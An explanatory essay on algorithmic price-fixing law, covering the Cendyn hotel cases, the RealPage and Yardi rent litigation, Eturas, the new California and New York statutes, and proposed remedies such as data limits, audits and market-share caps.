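Courts judge most other agreements, including agreements to exchange information, under the rule of reason. The plaintiffs have to define a market and show harm in it, and the court weighs that harm against any benefits. The choice of rule matters a great deal for apartments, where Calder-Wang and Kim estimate the effect of coordination at only 1.4% of the rent and other economists dispute even that. Under the per se rule, that dispute would affect damages but not whether the landlords broke the law.

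### One program, two appeals courts

Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over the same software, GuestREV, which Rainmaker developed and Cendyn bought in 2019. Caesars was a defendant in both cases. The Las Vegas guests lost, but the Atlantic City guests may continue their case.

The Las Vegas guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the program's recommendations. A trial judge dismissed that claim, and the guests dropped it on appeal. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, decided in August 2025, the Ninth Circuit therefore considered only their other claim, that the hotels' separate software licences together raised room prices.

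The judges rejected it without examining effects. They compared the licences to ordinary contracts for a service. Competing hotels may hire the same market research firm and all learn that their guests would pay for a late check-out, but each still wants to win guests from the others. The licences left each hotel free to charge what it liked. Law360's *Gibson, et al. v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* records that the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case in December 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review it on 20 April 2026.

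The market research example doesn't capture economists' concern about a common provider, because a research firm tells hotels about their guests but doesn't choose their prices. In the invented market, a provider that chooses every firm's prices gains from making them fluctuate more than the firms would choose alone, even if it has no agreement with anyone. The Ninth Circuit left some room for such cases. It said in footnotes that its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential data among its clients, and that it was not deciding whether a firm may hand over binding control of its prices.

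The Atlantic City ruling, on 29 July 2026, was the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing proceed, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026). These guests had kept their claim that the hotels agreed with one another. They alleged that the software combined the hotels' private data on prices and occupancy, that the hotels followed its recommendations 90% of the time, that staff needed special permission to override a price, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it did so.

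A casino hotel earns most of its money from gambling, so it has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms. Yet in 2022 the hotels allegedly rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. The court could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for hotels keeping their rates up while rooms stood empty. Other explanations are possible. American consumer prices rose by about 14% over those three years, which included the pandemic, and higher staff costs would also lead a hotel to charge more and fill fewer rooms. The figures are enough to justify looking at the hotels' records, which is all the court decided.

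The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the courts considered different claims. The claim before the Third Circuit alleged both an agreement among the hotels themselves (the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy) and pooling of their private data, while the claim before the Ninth Circuit alleged neither. But the guests in both cities were describing the same program, and neither court has settled the factual question of whether it pools hotels' data.

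### Automatic illegality or a full inquiry

The renters' cases against RealPage and its competitor Yardi raised the other issue of which rule to apply. Smithson's *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* compares them. In both, the judge found it plausible that landlords had conspired, because the software allegedly combined competitors' confidential data and landlords had kept rents up while vacancies rose.

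In the RealPage case, a federal judge in Tennessee chose the rule of reason because the technology was new and the landlords had joined at different times, had not spoken to one another directly, had not handed over their pricing completely and had no way to punish members who deviated. A&O Shearman's *Washington District Court Denies Motion To Dismiss In Algorithmic Rent Price-Fixing Case* reports that Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Washington State, chose the per se rule in the Yardi case in December 2024. Lasnik expressly disagreed with the Tennessee ruling. According to Hogan Lovells, he relied on an old Supreme Court principle that the machinery competitors use to fix prices is "immaterial".

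Lasnik's reasoning is more persuasive. Staggered entry and loose discipline are reasons to doubt that landlords agreed at all. If they did agree to fix rents, it is hard to see why a badly run cartel should get a more lenient rule than a well-run one.

### Pooled data, delegation and adoption

Pooling of private data was the fact that best distinguished the cases that survived from those that failed in these courts, but it is a doubtful guide to whether firms agreed. Harrington says plaintiffs are almost certainly wrong when they describe pooling, as they often do, as firms sharing secrets with competitors if the provider returns only a recommended price. The training process is too complex for a client to infer a competitor's data from its own price. The Third Circuit took a different view, writing that firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of such data.

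Pooling data is better evidence of the provider's capabilities than of its clients' intent, because an honest provider would want the same data.

Whether firms delegate pricing to the software is more informative, since a cartel needs its members to follow the agreed price. The hotels argued that they could always override the software. The Third Circuit answered that firms break the law when they agree on a price, even if they don't always charge it, though it said that routine departures from the recommendations might defeat a claim. Clients may also accept most recommendations because they trust honest advice, so a high acceptance rate is stronger evidence of collusion when the provider makes overriding difficult, as alleged in Atlantic City.

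The timing of adoption has mattered least. The Atlantic City hotels signed up for the software over 14 years, and the trial judge thought this ruled out a common plan. The appeals court looked instead at whether the hotels were all using the software when prices rose. That approach is sensible because a cartel can form among existing clients long after the last one joined.

The strength of these allegations depends on evidence that usually emerges only later. In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, renters in California also alleged that Yardi's software shared landlords' private rents. Yardi handed over its source code, which showed that the program didn't use other clients' confidential data to recommend rents. In October 2025, a state judge ruled for Yardi without a trial. Inside Class Actions calls it the first algorithmic price-fixing case to be decided at that stage. The Washington case against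 Yardi continues. Law360's *Duffy v. Yardi Systems Inc et al* shows that in March 2026 renters opposed Yardi's request for a similar ruling.

### A message on a Lithuanian booking system

European law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. A concerted practice is coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation, without reaching an agreement. The leading case on shared software is *Eturas*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in January 2016.

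Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. In 2009 the system's administrator sent them a message through it announcing a 3% cap on discounts for online bookings, then changed the software to apply the cap. An agency could still offer a bigger discount, but only by taking extra technical steps. There was no evidence that the agencies had discussed the cap with one another.

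The court held that an agency that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part, unless it distanced itself by objecting publicly or reporting the message to the authorities. An agency could also rebut the presumption by showing that it had regularly given larger discounts. A national court could not infer that an agency knew about the message just because the message was sent, and had to give each agency a chance to show that it hadn't known.

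This makes silence riskier in Europe than in the United States. If a provider told all its clients that its software was raising their margins and they kept using it, those facts would be strong evidence of a concerted practice under *Eturas*. In an American court they would be plus factors. The judgment does little about a provider that builds a markup into its algorithm without telling its clients, because they can't distance themselves from something they don't know about.

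### Where the RealPage cases stand

Under its November 2025 settlement with the Department of Justice, RealPage may use competitors' private data only to train models on year-old records, and may not train models to detect geographic effects within a state, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords for sensitive information, remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

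The limits in a Department of Justice judgment for the rental market cover competitively sensitive information. This includes signed rents, discounts, visits, applications, vacancies and lease end dates, if someone could reasonably use the information to work out supply, demand or prices at a property.

Nine states are still suing RealPage. In early October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss their case, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026). The states want a court order to stop RealPage and its clients from sharing private information and coordinating rents. Blackstone's LivCor, one of the landlords they sued, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data.

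Strupp reports that renters brought their own suits against RealPage and about 50 large landlords in late 2022 and early 2023. Calder-Wang and Kim estimated that coordination cost renters $105 million a month in 2019. At that rate, the court-approved settlements of nearly $360 million equal about three and a half months of harm, though the estimate covers the whole country, including landlords who were not sued.

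The renters' deals also limit what some states can recover. In July 2026 the Tennessee judge ruled that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington State and the District of Columbia could seek fines and court orders but not compensation for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District's own jury trial. No American jury has yet decided whether landlords who used RealPage's software formed a cartel.

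### What California and New York prohibit

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect in January 2026 and applies to every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, including public data, to recommend or influence a price. The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement that restrains trade, or when someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price.

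The first prohibition mostly restates existing law, while the second goes further because it requires no agreement among competitors. A provider might break the second prohibition by threatening to drop clients for undercutting, although the law doesn't define coercion. It would not break that prohibition by recommending a price of 55 in the invented market if clients were free to ignore the recommendation.

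The law also makes it easier to start a case under California's antitrust statute. Plaintiffs need only show that an agreement is plausible, and don't have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This lower standard could matter more than the new prohibitions, since many of these cases have depended on whether the judge would let the plaintiffs see the software.

New York's law applies only to housing, but it is much stricter. It covers software that collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them and recommends rents or other lease terms. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents based on those recommendations as having agreed not to compete, so nobody has to prove that the landlords made an agreement with each other. It covers old data as well as new, and data used only for training. Software that complies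 with RealPage's federal settlement could still be illegal in New York if it was trained on other landlords' old leases.

RealPage has challenged the law as a violation of free speech, arguing that it bans advice based on public information. Its request to block enforcement was pending in January 2026, according to Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). San Francisco's ordinance and a Connecticut law that took effect in January 2026 are narrower because they cover only software that uses competitors' private data. Harrington notes that competition authorities in Brazil and Canada are investigating pricing software at petrol stations.

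### What limits on data would miss

A ban on pooling private data makes local forecasts less accurate, and in Harrington's model a less useful algorithm supports a smaller markup. Suppose demand in the invented market has its usual standard deviation of 30 and the provider can use only each client's own records, which predict half of the variation in demand. Clients would then accept an average price of up to about 48, compared with 54 with perfect forecasts. The competitive price is 40, so the ban removes less than half of the markup. The rest remains because the provider can still aim for the clients' joint profit.

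An age limit on training data would also fail to prevent unintentional errors in estimating lost sales. Software trained only on data in which its clients' prices move together can recommend a price of 55, however recent the data are.

A data ban does more to hinder monitoring, because a provider that can't use one client's current rents to advise another will find it harder to respond when a landlord undercuts the others. But the provider still receives each client's own prices, and sellers that post their prices openly, such as petrol stations and online shops, don't need private data to monitor one another.

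### What a ban on common algorithms would miss

New York's approach removes the hub, regardless of what data it uses or what it maximises. It also removes a shared provider's unilateral incentive to exaggerate price swings, which a data ban leaves in place.

The ban doesn't cover separate algorithms that learn not to undercut each other, or a fast firm whose price-matching discourages a slower one from cutting prices. Large landlords could build their own software, while small ones might have to go back to setting rents by hand, which would give the large ones an advantage. The ban's effect on tenants is harder to judge. In the hypothetical market, customers are better off when firms can't forecast demand, but that market has unlimited supply. Apartments stand empty when the rent is too high, and during the 2009 recession, landlords who used pricing software charged less than those who didn't.

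### Audits and rules about design

Testing an algorithm's behavior could be an alternative to restricting the information it can use. Harrington suggests that an auditor run a provider's algorithm at different adoption rates and check whether prices rise in most states of demand. The table shows what an auditor would find in the invented market.

| Share of firms using the algorithm | Agreement, strong demand | Agreement, weak demand | No agreement, strong demand | No agreement, weak demand |
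|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 56 | 36 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 70 | 40 | 55 | 25 |

With an agreement, both prices rise as more firms join. Without one, the price rises when demand is strong and falls when it is weak.

Testing the software's outputs would catch the honest mistake about lost sales, which someone reading the code for signs of a conspiracy might miss. It would not catch a cartel whose members agree to add 10% to whatever the software recommends. Testing also requires access to the software, which plaintiffs normally get only after a judge has let their case proceed. And a provider may retrain its models several times a year, so an audit can soon be out of date.

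Harrington divides the possible harm from a common provider into three kinds: an agreement to fix prices, an agreement to exchange information, and harm that the provider causes without its clients' request, approval or knowledge. Section 1 can reach the first two but not the third, which involves no agreement among competitors. Harrington and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein wrote *A Remedy for Third-Party Pricing Algorithms* (2025) about this gap.

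Any remedy for it has to govern how the provider designs or sells its algorithm. One possible rule would require the provider to maximise each client's own profit, taking competitors' prices as given. In the invented market, this would reduce the price swings and benefit customers by about 87 per firm and period. The rule would help most where clients judge software by comparing their profits before and after buying it, because a provider could then profit by building in the whole joint-profit price.

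Such a rule is easy to state for a one-equation model but hard to enforce for a neural network. Whoever drafts it would also have to decide what counts as taking competitors' prices as given, since clients pay partly for good forecasts of those prices.

### Limits on a provider's share

A cap on how much of a market one provider may price would work by limiting the share of firms that use its software. If a colluding provider served 30% of the firms in the invented market, its best average price would be about 43, compared with 55 if it served them all. Neither California nor New York has such a cap.

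A cap on a provider's market share would have to apply locally, because a provider with a tenth of the country's rented homes can price most of the large buildings in one neighbourhood. The cap would fail if several providers colluded, since four that each served a quarter of the firms could still sustain 55. It would also force some sellers to use software they think is worse, even if the leading provider had done nothing wrong. Nobody knows where to set the cap. Eschenbaum's figure of 30% for Australian batteries may be only the point at which the test begins to detect coordination.

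### Too much law or too little

In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Gardner and Londoño (2026) argue that existing law is enough. Courts dismissed the Las Vegas case, where the software allegedly only gave advice, and the government obtained limits on RealPage's use of private data without a new statute. Gardner and Londoño would rather make entry easier, for example by relaxing the zoning rules that restrict new housing.

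Gardner and Londoño's advice to build more housing is sound, because new housing would lower rents whether or not landlords coordinate, but it takes years to work. Their account of the Las Vegas software is less reliable. They say it collects no proprietary data, while the Ninth Circuit's opinion describes hotels continuously sending it private prices and occupancy. The guests failed to allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another. Gardner and Londoño also concede that a settlement binds only the parties that sign it. Yardi and other providers are free to do what RealPage has promised to stop.

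The technology think tank ITIF takes a similar position in its *Comments to Competition Bureau of Canada Regarding Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. It warns that treating a common algorithm as an agreement would discourage useful software, including cheap tools that help small firms compete with large ones. It also opposes extending the law to tacit collusion, because courts would end up regulating prices. But it supports targeted audits, and it wants authorities to focus on shared tools that exchange sensitive data in real time in concentrated markets where prices move in parallel. Those criteria closely match the allegations against RealPage, so ITIF and supporters of data limits disagree mainly about whether to write a general rule or proceed case by case.

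Case-by-case enforcement is slow. The renters' suits took about four years to settle and produced no ruling on whether the landlords had colluded. A general rule lets providers know in advance what they may do, but it also prohibits some harmless software.

Critics on the other side think the courts have left a gap in the law. The American Antitrust Institute argues that the Ninth Circuit exempted a class of contracts even from the rule of reason, so competitors could all use the same pricing software without any court examining its effects. Economic Liberties' *Ruling on Atlantic City Casino Pricing Algorithm is a Warning Shot* (2026) welcomes the Third Circuit's decision as a warning to companies that use algorithms to do what would be illegal if their executives did it in person.

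The Third Circuit's decision doesn't close that gap, because it still requires an agreement among the hotels. The Institute's objection is strongest for a provider that raises prices on its own. The Ninth Circuit feared that the guests' theory would force a hotel to defend its room rates in court because it had hired a painter. A court could avoid that result by limiting the inquiry to contracts under which one company recommends prices to competitors, since a painter doesn't influence room rates.
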